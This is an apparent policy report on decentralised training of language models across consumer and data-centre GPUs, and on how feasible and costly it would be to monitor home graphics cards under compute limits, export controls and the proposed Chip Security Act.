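INTELLECT-1 proved that training across continents was possible, but the model was weak. In Lidin and colleagues' comparison, it scored lower on all seven benchmarks than Meta's Llama 2 7B, a smaller model from 2023. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25 percent, INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 percent and Llama 2 7B scored 41.7 percent. Llama 2 7B had twice as much training data, which could also explain the gap. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from the start-up Nous Research, did no better than guessing on MMLU. Lidin and colleagues do not say what hardware Consilience was trained on.

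Covenant-72B was much better. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, against 65.6 for Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in data centres on nearly twice as much text. It fell behind on some other tests, including HellaSwag, which measures how well a model picks the likely continuation of a passage (80.6 against 84.3). These results show that a group of strangers can match a conventional run of similar size, but this does not put the group near the frontier, since Llama 2 dates from 2023. The newsletter issue *ImportAI 449* judged that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

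Anyone with at least eight B200s could join the Covenant-72B run without prior approval, but few private individuals own that much hardware. By NVIDIA's figures, eight B200s are about as fast as 18 H100s, so each participant alone would have exceeded the draft agreement's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, whereas an INTELLECT-1 server with eight H100s would have stayed under it. Monitoring gaming cards would not have affected either run, but a strict rule on small clusters of data-centre chips might have covered both.

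### The run on consumer cards

Pluralis-8B is the strongest evidence that consumer cards can contribute to a sizeable model. Pluralis trained it over 40 days in May and June 2026 and excluded powerful data-centre chips. Of the 330 machines that outsiders contributed, 55 percent had an RTX 4090 or RTX 5090 gaming card. Another 23 percent had professional workstation cards, and 22 percent had the L40S, a data-centre card of similar power. By late June, the L40S had become the most common card.

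The model had seven stages, each a group of consecutive layers, and several machines held copies of each stage. Outsiders could join only the five middle stages. Pluralis ran the first and last stages, which together held 12 of the model's 32 layers, on its own cloud machines because it wanted stable hardware there. Those two stages had about 30 percent of the total computing speed. Pluralis also kept four machines in each middle stage, so it contributed 44 machines in total, and outsiders contributed about 60. Avraham and colleagues write that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes".

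Machines holding the same stage also had to keep their parameters in agreement. Every 20 steps they averaged 5 percent of the parameters while training continued, covering all of them every 400 steps. A new machine downloaded the current parameters and at first received the averages without contributing to them, so that outdated values did not set the others back. When many contributors left at once around step 40,000, training got worse but recovered within a few thousand steps.

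The machines had a combined peak speed of about 40 H100-equivalents. Avraham and colleagues found that the system was 63 percent as efficient as a conventional H100 cluster training a similar model, so about 25 H100s in one place could have done the same work in the same time. The training error stayed slightly above that of a centralised run with the same model design, though the centralised run covered only the first 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. The researchers were testing the system and did not try to produce a competitive model.

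Many contributors probably rented machines or used equipment at work, although the choice of cards suggests home computers. To take part, a contributor needed a card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of main memory, a download speed of 200 megabits per second and a network delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. These requirements exclude most gaming PCs. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of main memory and a download speed of 703 megabits per second, which is typical of a server. If many of the machines were rented, a regulator could reach part of this hardware through hosting companies without monitoring anybody's home.

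Volunteers have trained smaller models on ordinary computers. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes an earlier project that finished a training run on volunteers' consumer hardware in 22 days. A server with eight V100s, an older data-centre chip, would have needed over three months. Each volunteer held a full copy of the model, so it had to be small enough to fit on the participants' GPUs.

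Post-training may suit home hardware better than pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, the model attempts many problems, software scores the answers, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful answers more likely. Most of the work is generating answers, which requires only enough memory to run the model. Prime Intellect divided the work this way for INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 machines generated answers for a 32-billion-parameter model and a smaller set updated it. Generating the answers took four times as much compute as updating the model. But a later evaluation cited by Kryś and colleagues suggested that the model performed worse than the one it started from. They could not tell whether decentralisation caused this or weaknesses in the training method that would also appear in a data centre.

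### How far could it grow?

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest decentralised training runs had grown by a factor of 600,000 since 2020, or about 20× a year. The leading companies' largest runs still used about a thousand times more compute, but theirs was growing at about 5× a year. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI does not expect that to happen this decade, because it doubts that the projects can gather enough hardware.

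The runs published since then suggest slower growth. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and was reported about 15 months later. Compute therefore grew roughly 5× a year, no faster than at the leading companies. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but they give no sign that the gap is closing.

Epoch AI looked at two existing networks to judge how much hardware a decentralised project might attract. The lower figure comes from Folding@home, where volunteers lend their computers to simulate how proteins move. It peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second in 2020. At that speed, a network would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is similar to the amount used to train GPT-4 and twice the EU's threshold. The higher figure comes from Bitcoin, whose miners own equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI data centre capable of 3 × 10^27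 FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised runs could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times their size in 2025, enough for three to six more years of rapid growth.

Both comparisons are loose. Kryś and colleagues put Folding@home's peak at about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million ordinary processors, with the GPUs supplying about 94 percent of the speed. They warn against converting that speed directly into AI training, because the calculations are very different. For its figure of 2 × 10^25, Epoch AI assumes the network would run at full speed for 100 days, but the machines in the Pluralis-8B run achieved about a quarter of their peak.

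But graphics cards have become much faster since 2020. Folding@home's GPUs averaged about 8 trillion FLOP per second each, compared with 210 trillion for an RTX 5090. If volunteers supplied 280,000 RTX 5090s and the network ran at a quarter of its peak speed, it would pass 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Nobody has come close to coordinating so many. Pluralis limited its run to 60 outside machines at a time and chose not to add more to the slowest stage, because extra copies of that stage would have drifted further apart and slowed the learning.

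Long notes that volunteer networks peaked at about a hundredth of the computing power that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024, while Bitcoin mining, which pays its participants, drew an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022. He argues that a training network that rewarded its contributors could outgrow any single company. His employer is trying to build such a network, so he has an interest in this conclusion. Bitcoin miners earn a currency they can sell at once, while a share in a model is worth something only if people pay to use the model. Mining equipment also performs no floating-point operations, so a training network would need different hardware.

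Nobody has published a good estimate of how much consumer computing power a training run could use. Kryś and colleagues leave the question to future work, and Epoch AI's count of the world's AI chips leaves out gaming cards. A useful estimate would have to count the cards with enough memory and a fast, stable connection, then guess how many owners would lend them for weeks. The Pluralis-8B run offers limited evidence of owners' willingness. Over about five weeks, it received requests to join from 612 internet addresses and admitted 208. More owners might have come forward if the entry requirements had been lower, the places less scarce or the pay attractive, but a Folding@home for AI would need hundreds of thousands of them.

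## How would consumer GPUs be monitored, and at what cost?

To stop such a network, a regulator would have to find its members among well over 100 million graphics cards. Researchers have proposed several ways to monitor AI chips, but designed them for data centres, where a company keeps thousands of chips in one known building and employs people who can deal with inspectors. A home may have a single card, and its owner controls everything else in the computer.

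Ansari rates the readiness of 20 such mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means working systems exist, and "near-term" means engineers could build one without new research. "Requires R&D" means the idea is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means it is only a concept. The ratings are based on one author's reading of the literature. They apply to data-centre hardware, so they are probably too favourable for hardware in homes. The table gives the ratings for the six mechanisms a government might try to extend to consumer cards.

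| Mechanism | Rating for AI hardware | What an authority would learn about a card at home |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership registry | Near-term | Who owns it |
| Location verification | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware requires R&D | Roughly which country or region it is in |
| Time-limited operating licence | Near-term using existing security features; requires R&D to resist determined attackers | Only that the card has asked for a renewal |
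| On-chip counting of operations | Requires R&D | How much calculation it has done |
| Workload classification | Currently deployable in cooperative data centres; near-term against evasion | What kind of work it is probably doing |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for coarse detection; near-term for identifying AI | How much electricity the household uses |

### How many cards are there?

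Makers shipped about 47 million graphics cards for PCs in the twelve months to June 2026. They shipped 12.0 million in the third quarter of 2025 (Peddie 2025, *Global add-in board market*) and 11.5 million in the fourth, according to the trade site I-Connect007. Shipments in the second quarter of 2026 were 12.5 million, 10 percent more than in the first (Peddie, *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*).

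Peddie's firm expects 193 million cards to be in use by the end of 2030, but such forecasts are unsteady. Its estimate for 2029 rose from 152 million to 172 million between consecutive quarterly reports. The calculations below use a cautious round figure of 100 million. Many of these cards have too little memory to be much use for training, but nobody has published a count of those that have enough.

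A rule covering every PC graphics processor, including those built into CPUs, would reach far more people. Peddie counted 76.6 million shipped in one quarter and forecast almost 3 billion in use by 2029 (*Q3’25 PC GPU shipments increased by 2.5% from last quarter*).

Data-centre hardware is much more concentrated than consumer GPUs, and Epoch AI could trace most frontier AI chips to their owners. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for their scheme, monitors a little over 700 declared nuclear facilities. An agency responsible for 100 million graphics cards would have more than 140,000 times as many items to track.

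### Can a consumer card prove what it is?

Most of these mechanisms depend on attestation, a cryptographic proof of a chip's identity and the software it runs. The manufacturer embeds a secret key in the chip. When a server sends a challenge, the chip uses the key to sign its reply and a report on its firmware, the basic software that controls the chip. Without attestation, an owner could alter the driver to send whatever reply the authority expected.

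NVIDIA does not appear to offer attestation on any current gaming card. *Supported Platforms*, NVIDIA's list of hardware for confidential computing (which includes attestation), names the H100, the H200, the B200 and the server edition of the RTX Pro 6000, but no card from GeForce, NVIDIA's consumer range. Intel (2026) lists the H100 and B200 as the NVIDIA chips that its attestation service supports. In a November 2024 thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*, a reply described support as "effectively just Hopper", the generation of the H100. According to NVIDIA's list, confidential computing also requires a server processor with its own security features, which a gaming PC normally lacks.

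The RTX 5090 belongs to the same Blackwell generation as the B200, so its chip may contain some of the necessary circuits, but NVIDIA does not support confidential computing on every Blackwell product. Another forum thread, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, confirms that the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI work, does not support it. If a gaming card has the circuits, NVIDIA could perhaps switch them on with a firmware update, but an update cannot add missing circuits.

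Even a good firmware update would reach only the owners who installed it. Scher and colleagues note that the owner of any AI chip could avoid monitoring by keeping the old firmware. They think engineers could retrofit existing AI chips in one to two years, provided governments were already tracking the chips. Nobody is tracking gaming cards, and anyone planning a prohibited training run would have a good reason to buy old ones.

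Offline computers raise a similar difficulty. If a card does not reply, the authority cannot tell whether it is broken, in a drawer, behind a firewall or running in a private cluster. A participant in decentralised training must be online to exchange updates, but can still block messages to the authority's server.

New cards would take years to replace old ones. Ansari cites an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that widespread deployment would take about 4 more years. The estimate is for data-centre chips, but 4 years for deployment is also plausible for gaming cards, because the forecast number in use is about four times annual sales. If work began at the start of 2027, most cards in use would have the mechanism between mid-2032 and early 2035.

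Algorithms might improve too quickly to allow that much time. At a threefold improvement each year, the draft agreement's limit would reach a single RTX 5090 in 3.9 years, well before monitoring was in place. Gundlach and colleagues' slower rate gives 5.8 years, which is near the lower end of the range. A government that planned to monitor consumer cards would therefore have to order the hardware changes before it knew whether it needed them.

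### An ownership registry

A registry gives each chip a unique identifier and records its location from manufacture to destruction. The first entry is easy to make because few factories produce advanced chips. Ansari reports that in 2023 fewer than two dozen could produce them at the 14-nanometre level or below. Recording retail sales is harder, because at current sales a worldwide registry would need about 130,000 new entries a day, each with a buyer's verified identity.

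Monitoring would also have to track cards as they move, change hands or break. For registered clusters, the draft agreement requires governments to update the register every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and treat a broken chip as a working one until officials have certified its destruction. If the same rules applied to gaming cards, selling a used card would require 14 days' notice, and the owner of a dead one would have to hand it over for supervised disposal. The register would also have to record gifts, house moves, inheritances and thefts.

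A laxer registry would soon be out of date. Motor vehicle registers stay fairly accurate partly because cars display their numbers in public and owners need the papers to drive them. A graphics card is hidden inside a computer and works just as well if its owner never reports the purchase. A registry would therefore need to be backed by a licence that the card could not run without.

An accurate registry could still show that one person had bought 50 cards, which would justify a closer look at that buyer. But it would not detect 50 strangers who each lent one card to the same training run.

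### Location verification

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how location verification would work against chip smuggling. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a challenge, and the chip signs it and sends it back. The server measures the delay to calculate the farthest away the chip could be. Satellite positioning would be a poor substitute because its signals are too weak to reach chips inside a data centre and are easy to fake.

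Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways. The greatest possible distance is therefore

distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time / 2.

A reply after 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. If the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur, that rules out China. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables take detours and every device on the way adds delay. If an opponent used a straight radio link, the chip could be up to 1,500 kilometres away, since radio waves travel at about 300 kilometres per millisecond.

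An owner can only add delay, so a chip can appear farther from a landmark than it is, but not nearer. The main way to cheat is to extract the chip's secret key and put it in another machine near the landmark.

Home connections make the location estimate much less precise. Suppose a broadband line adds 15 milliseconds to every reply. A reply from a card 100 kilometres from the landmark then arrives after 16 milliseconds, and the authority can conclude only that the card is within 1,600 kilometres. On a slow connection with a round trip of 80 milliseconds, the limit is 8,000 kilometres. More landmarks would not help, because their signals must also cross the slow last stretch to the house.

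Even a card's exact location would not show what the card is doing, which is what an authority worried about home training needs to know. An exporter needs to know only that a chip has not left Malaysia. Timing is also far too coarse to find a hidden cluster. An error of a tenth of a millisecond in the round trip shifts the distance estimate by 10 kilometres, so forty cards in one basement would look the same as forty cards spread across a city.

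Of the usual location checks, only timed replies could work for households. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a version of a US bill against smuggling, also lists on-site audits and certificates from companies, but these work only if a firm controls the chips.

### Time-limited operating licences

A licence would give owners a reason to cooperate, because without a valid one the card would stop or slow down. The most detailed design that Ansari describes, by the computer-security researcher James Petrie, works roughly as follows:

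1. The chip generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority.
2. The authority includes that number in a licence and signs it with a secret key.
3. The chip checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has built into its circuits. The random number prevents the owner from using an old licence again.
4. A valid licence tops up a usage allowance, which runs down as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops.

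A variant called offline licensing would slow an unlicensed chip to 1 percent of its normal speed. Intel already sells some processor features through a similar system, but nobody has built a version that resists an attacker with physical access to the chip. The security features on today's H100 protect cloud customers from one another and were not designed to withstand physical attack.

Breaking open chips one at a time takes skill and equipment, and Ansari expects that few attackers could do it at scale. Software flaws are a bigger problem for consumer cards. If one hobbyist found a way around the licence check and published it, millions of owners could use it the same day, even if they only wanted to avoid the inconvenience.

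A short licence would disable computers that are rarely online, including those of people who travel or have poor connections, but a long one would give a private cluster time to finish a training run before it had to report. An RTX 5090 running at half its 16-bit speed performs about 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP in 30 days, so 37 cards with 30-day licences could reach the draft agreement's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP before their first renewal.

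Some renewals would also fail. With 100 million cards and 30-day licences, the authority would issue about 3.3 million renewals a day. If one in a thousand failed, more than 3,000 people a day would be unable to run games on their computers and would need technical support.

A licence does not by itself show how the owner uses the card. Without other evidence, the authority would have no basis for refusing a renewal and would renew every licence automatically. It could at least tie each licence to a registered owner, so that a card would soon stop working after an unreported sale.

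Licensing the most powerful chips has some political support. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), US congressman Bill Foster plans to propose in 2027 that advanced processors need an operating licence, which each chip would verify before connecting.

### Counting operations on the chip

The draft agreement sets its training limits in FLOP, so a counter on the chip looks like the natural way to enforce them. Ansari compares three designs. The first, Petrie's, would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each able to count work and halt a part of the circuit. The second would put a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor all data entering and leaving the AI chip. The third would reuse performance counters that H100s already have. It is the cheapest but also the weakest, because engineers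 built those counters to find faults and anyone with firmware access can reach them.

The added circuitry would be small. Petrie's blocks need about 40,000 transistors each, so 10,000 of them would take 400 million, or 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that 40,000 per block would be enough once designers added protection against attackers who measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage. As of April 2026, nobody had manufactured either of the first two designs.

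Counting operations helps identify AI work in a large cluster, because few other activities need that much calculation in one place, but a home GPU's count could come from many sources. If someone plays games for three hours a day and the card averages a quarter of its 16-bit speed, it performs about 2 × 10^20 operations in a year. If 10,000 owners shared a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the size at which the draft agreement's ban begins, each card would contribute 10^20 FLOP, half of what the gamer's card performs in a year.

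No limit on individual cards could stop such a run without also stopping ordinary games. An authority would have to know which cards were working together and add up their counts. It could set a per-card limit that allowed gaming but caught a card that trained day and night for a year, which would reach about 3.3 × 10^21 operations. However, that limit could also catch people who run their cards constantly to render films or support medical research.

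### Recognising AI training

Workload classification is meant to solve this by identifying the type of work a chip is doing. Software learns to recognise AI training from measurements such as power use, network traffic, memory traffic and how busy the chip's cores are. Ansari reports that classifiers trained on records from a supercomputer at MIT recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody in that setting was trying to hide their work. No one has systematically tested how well classifiers perform when users disguise their work, and accuracy falls when a developer splits a training run between several cloud providers.

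Decentralised training is the extreme case of that splitting. A home card has no fast network to other chips for the classifier to measure, and a participant in a low-communication run may go more than half an hour between exchanges. A cloud company can also run the classifier outside its customers' control, but at home it would have to run either on the owner's computer, where the owner could tamper with it, or inside the chip.

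Ordinary games are also starting to resemble AI work. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* lists cores specifically for AI, and the company's guide to the card's architecture describes neural networks that compress textures, calculate light and draw faces. A classifier for home GPUs would have to distinguish training a language model from playing games that use such networks, editing video, and running a downloaded chatbot. Nobody has published an accuracy figure for that task.

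Electricity use is a cruder signal, but an authority could measure it from outside the house. Training BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. An RTX 5090 draws up to 575 watts, or at most about 14 kilowatt-hours a day, and an electric heater can easily use more. A room with 40 such cards would draw 23 kilowatts around the clock, which a utility company would notice. Power monitoring might therefore detect a home cluster but not a single participant in a distributed run. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other activities for AI training, even in data centres.

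### The false-alarm problem

Suppose that an authority checks 100 million cards, that 100 of them are taking part in prohibited training, and that the classifier is right 95 percent of the time for guilty and innocent owners alike. One check gives

100 × 0.95 = 95 misused cards flagged,

99,999,900 × 0.05 ≈ 5 million innocent cards flagged.

Only one flag in about 53,000 would be correct. If an official spent one hour on each flag, a single check would occupy about 2,800 people for a year.

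The same classifier could be quite useful in data centres. Among 1,000 facilities with 10 offenders, it would flag 9 or 10 of the offenders and about 50 of the others. Roughly one flag in six would be right, and inspectors could visit all 60 sites. The classifier is equally accurate in both cases, but the results differ because offenders are much rarer among home users.

Repeated checks help only if the mistakes are independent. If they are, requiring three positive results would reduce the number of wrongly flagged cards to 12,500 and still catch about 86 of the 100 misused cards. But most mistakes would probably come from what people regularly do with their computers. Somebody who renders animation every night would fail all three checks for the same reason.

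For half of the flags to be correct after one check, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one innocent card in a million, a rate 50,000 times lower than the one assumed. The share of correct flags rises as misuse becomes more common, reaching about one in 20 for a network of 280,000 cards, the size of Folding@home at its peak. An authority would not need to catch everybody, because a few participants could lead it to the organisers. But it might find the organisers faster by joining the network, since a project that wants hundreds of thousands of volunteers has to advertise.

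### Who would pay?

No published estimate covers the cost of monitoring consumer GPUs. Ansari leaves economic costs out of the feasibility ratings, even for data-centre chips. Of the six mechanisms, the sources give cost figures only for location verification. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne estimate that setting up and maintaining a system with a few dozen landmark servers would cost under $1 million over several years. According to Transformer, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, expects 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, which comes to between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. A trial with H100s used rented cloud servers, so the true cost could be lower. Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington found timed signals cheaper than inspections or company declarations.

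These sums are tiny. Checking the location of 100 million cards once a day would mean only about 1,200 checks a second, so servers would not be the main expense. Most of the cost would come from staff, hardware and lost use, which can only be estimated roughly.

GPU makers would pay for design, testing and secure key storage, and would probably pass the cost on to buyers. The graphics card market was worth $8.8 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or about $730 per card. At that rate of sales, a 1 percent price rise would cost buyers about $350 million a year worldwide. A maker whose cards needed a government licence might also lose sales to one whose cards did not.

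Owners would have to deal with failed renewals, paperwork and wrongful suspicion. If a government banned unmonitored cards, it would also have to decide what to do about those people already owned. Replacing 100 million of them at the average price would cost about $73 billion. Compensating owners at second-hand value would cost less, and buying back only the most powerful cards would cost even less, but any old cards that owners kept would still work.

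The agency would run the registry, issue the licences, answer questions from the public and investigate flags. Each dollar of annual spending per card would add $100 million to its yearly budget. Investigation costs are the hardest to predict, because they depend on the false-alarm rate and because officers would need legal grounds to enter a home.

### Why the draft agreement stops at 16 H100s

Costs like these help explain why Scher and colleagues, whose proposal is among the strictest, exempt individual gaming cards. They set the limit at 16 chips because it fit the training bands, spared people who own "a few old gaming consoles", and was, they thought, about as low as anybody could enforce. They think clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably are too, but they are uncertain about clusters of 1,000. They expect even the limit of 16 to be challenging to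 enforce.

The limit covers memory as well as speed, so that people cannot evade it by linking many slow chips. The memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes, the total for sixteen H100s. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, so 41 of them in one building would exceed the memory limit, while about 76 would exceed the speed limit. Chips in different places also count as one cluster if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total. The draft sets that figure above the speed of ordinary internet connections so that private users do not cross it.

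Scher and colleagues think that whatever people can train on 16 H100s in a realistic time probably poses minimal risk, but only if their ban on research into better algorithms is also in place. They mention 8 H100-equivalents as a possible next step and would let the agreement's technical body make the change.

Below the limit, the draft calls only for "reasonable efforts" by governments to monitor chip sales above one H100-equivalent and to notice when someone assembles a new cluster. The drafters considered requiring registration of all such chips and sales but decided against it. They expected few powerful chips to remain unaccounted for once governments had registered every cluster, and they hoped whistleblowers would report most attempts to build new ones.

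That reasoning suits H100s, which companies mostly keep in clusters. It is weaker for gaming cards, which their makers sell one at a time to millions of people. A single RTX 5090 is about a fifth of an H100-equivalent, so governments would not monitor its sale. An order of five would just pass the threshold, but buying the same five from different shops would not, unless the shops pooled their records. As gaming cards get faster, the threshold will cover smaller purchases. If the speed of the top gaming card grew 1.3× a year, the rate at which computing speed per dollar has been improving, one card would match an H100 in about six years. Governments would then be committed to monitoring the sale of even a single high-end gaming PC.

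## Have consumer graphics cards been restricted before?

NVIDIA and the US government have both restricted gaming cards, though neither was trying to control what people train at home. In 2021 NVIDIA made its cards run slower when mining cryptocurrency. Since October 2023 the United States has controlled exports of the fastest models. The Chip Security Act, a bill now close to passing in Congress, would require checks on where advanced chips sent abroad are located. Its first version would have covered some gaming cards.

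### The mining limiter

Miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum earned coins by having their computers repeat a calculation called hashing as fast as possible. Gaming cards did this well, so miners competed with gamers to buy them. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021), a post on NVIDIA's blog, announced the company's response. The driver (the software that controls the card) for the new RTX 3060 would check for specific attributes of Ethereum's algorithm and cut the mining speed by about half if it found them. Miners could buy a separate line of processors that had no display outputs and were useless for games.

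Ethereum mining was easier for NVIDIA to recognize than AI training would be for an authority. Every Ethereum miner had to run the same algorithm, because the network rejected the results of any other, whereas AI developers can change a model's design, the precision of the arithmetic and the order of the calculations. Modern games also run neural networks, which makes them harder to distinguish from AI training. Even with the easier task, NVIDIA's limiter was not very precise. Guru3D's *In the latest driver, NVIDIA removes the hashrate limiter for RTX 30-series* describes it as slowing all mining that made heavy use of memory. This did gamers no harm, but a limiter that mistook a game for AI training would slow the card for gamers, its intended users.

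The limiter also depended on owners running the right software. Within weeks of the RTX 3060's launch, NVIDIA accidentally published a driver containing internal development code that removed the limit in some configurations. The company later restored the limit with a new driver, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*, but miners whose cards already ran without the limit had no reason to install the new driver. From May 2021 NVIDIA sold versions of other cards with the limiter, and eventually extended it to the whole RTX 30 series except the RTX 3090. Cards sold before these changes kept their full speed.

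Outside developers defeated the limiter within about a year, and in October 2022 NVIDIA apparently dropped it. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that an owner's card mined at twice its usual speed after he installed the latest driver, although the release notes did not mention any change. The limiter had little purpose by then because, as eTeknix noted, Ethereum had just moved to "proof of stake", a system in which people validate transactions by pledging coins they own instead of mining.

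NVIDIA's mining limiter is the only one of the three cases in which a consumer card responded to what its owner was computing. It shows that a manufacturer can ship such a control to ordinary buyers without a registry or inspectors. However, a treaty against dangerous training might not survive one successful evasion, whereas NVIDIA lost only some goodwill among gamers when a miner got round the limiter.

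A similar limit on AI training would also cause only a short delay. If it halved a card's speed, a project would need twice as many cards, or its organisers could wait until better algorithms halved the compute they need. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, that would take about seven and a half months.

### Export controls on the fastest gaming cards

In October 2023 the US Commerce Department extended its export controls to more of the chips that China could use for AI. The rule scores each chip by its total processing performance, which is

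score = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation.

A chip that performs 100 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers therefore scores 800. The rule uses the chip's highest score at any precision and counts only dense arithmetic. A chip that scores 4,800 or more falls under product code 3A090, and an exporter needs permission to send it to China and some other countries.

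Data centre chips with scores as low as 1,600 can fall under the code, depending on their performance per unit area of silicon. If a maker neither designs nor markets a chip for data centres, only the 4,800 limit applies. The department also let exporters of consumer chips above that limit notify it in advance instead of applying for a full licence. The controls excluded almost all gaming cards but covered NVIDIA's fastest at the time, the RTX 4090.

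NVIDIA responded by making slower cards for the Chinese market. It released the RTX 4090 D in December 2023 and the RTX 5090 D in January 2025. The table applies the formula to NVIDIA's advertised AI speeds, halved to give dense figures.

| Chip or card | Dense speed (trillion operations per second) | Bit length | Score | Above 4,800? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | Yes |
| RTX 4090 | 660.5 | 8 | 5,284 | Yes |
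| RTX 4090 D | 588.5 | 8 | 4,708 | No |
| RTX 5090 | 1,676 | 4 | 6,704 | Yes |
| RTX 5090 D | 1,187.5 | 4 | 4,750 | No |

NVIDIA cut the RTX 4090 D's processing cores by 11 percent, which also made the card somewhat slower in games. The RTX 5090 D is a more interesting precedent because NVIDIA cut its AI speed by 29 percent but gave it as many general-purpose cores as the RTX 5090. A company can therefore sell a gaming card that is deliberately worse at AI but still good at games. In August 2025 NVIDIA released a second version of the RTX 5090 D with 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32. At the estimated 16 bytes per parameter, that lowers the largest model one card can train from about 2 billion parameters to 1.5 billion.

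None of this would seriously hinder a decentralised training run. Nine RTX 4090 Ds together compute slightly faster than eight RTX 4090s, and the rule does not limit how many a customer may buy. Even the 24-gigabyte card has as much memory as Pluralis required of its contributors. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they would make up for a 29 percent cut in speed in less than four months.

The controls have also been evaded. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites an investigation of trade between 2022 and 2025 by C4ADS, a US non-profit. C4ADS identified $13.4 million worth of A100, H100 and AD102-series GPUs moving along routes used to bring restricted chips into China. The AD102 is the chip in the RTX 4090, but NVIDIA also uses it in professional and data-centre cards, so the total does not show how many were gaming cards.

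Product code 3A090 was still in use in mid-2026, but recent rule changes have mainly concerned data centres. The Trump administration has allowed case-by-case sales to China of the H200, a data-centre chip with more than twice the RTX 5090's score. NVIDIA has since stopped selling the H200 in China, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China, according to Kasanmascheff (2026) in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. An operator may also need a licence to start supplying such a company from chips already on site. The department has thus begun to regulate who uses a chip after its sale, though only through businesses that rent out computing power.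 A person in the United States can buy any number of RTX 5090s without a licence and use them for anything legal.

### Does the Chip Security Act cover gaming cards?

The Chip Security Act would address smuggling by requiring exported chips to have some way of verifying their location. Whether it would apply to gaming cards depends on the version of the bill. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), as introduced on 8 May 2025, covers every product under code 3A090 and three related codes, with no exception for consumer hardware. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) uses the same codes. Under the October 2023 criteria, both bills would have covered the RTX 4090, the RTX 5090 and PCs containing them, but not slower gaming cards or the versions made for China.

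Those bills would have required location verification within 180 days on any covered product sent to any foreign country. They would also have applied to "in-country transfers", a term in US export law for a change of user or use within one foreign country. Read literally, the term could cover a gamer in Germany selling an RTX 5090 to a neighbour. Since NVIDIA does not appear to offer attestation on gaming cards, it would have had to add some other location check or stop exporting its best gaming card.

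Later drafts were narrower. The July 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee kept the codes but let the Secretary of Commerce limit them to chips marketed for AI data centres. In June 2026 the bill's House sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered a longer text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. That text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), excludes gaming cards outright and every chip inside the United States.

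| | Introduced in May 2025 | Offered in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | All those under the listed export codes | Only those designed or marketed for data centres |
| Territory | Exports and transfers abroad | Exports and transfers abroad, with an explicit exclusion for chips in the United States |
| Accepted checks | Location verification | Location verification, on-site audits, or regular declarations by a trusted company |
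| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year |
| Possible later measures | Verifying workloads; changing how illegally acquired chips function | Mainly protection against tampering, with no instruction to require kill switches |

The last row matters most for home monitoring. The 2025 bills, which could have led towards workload monitoring, directed the Secretary to study ways to verify what a chip is computing and ways to alter smuggled chips, and to require any that proved appropriate. The 2026 text omits both items and does not direct the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware.

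The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version between those two drafts, on 26 March 2026. The vote was 42 to 0, according to Bill Huizenga's office in *UNANIMOUS*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) says that version applies to "advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips" and allows audits, legal declarations or location trackers. It does not mention gaming cards. The drafts before and after the committee's version both provided for a data-centre limit, so the committee's version probably did too.

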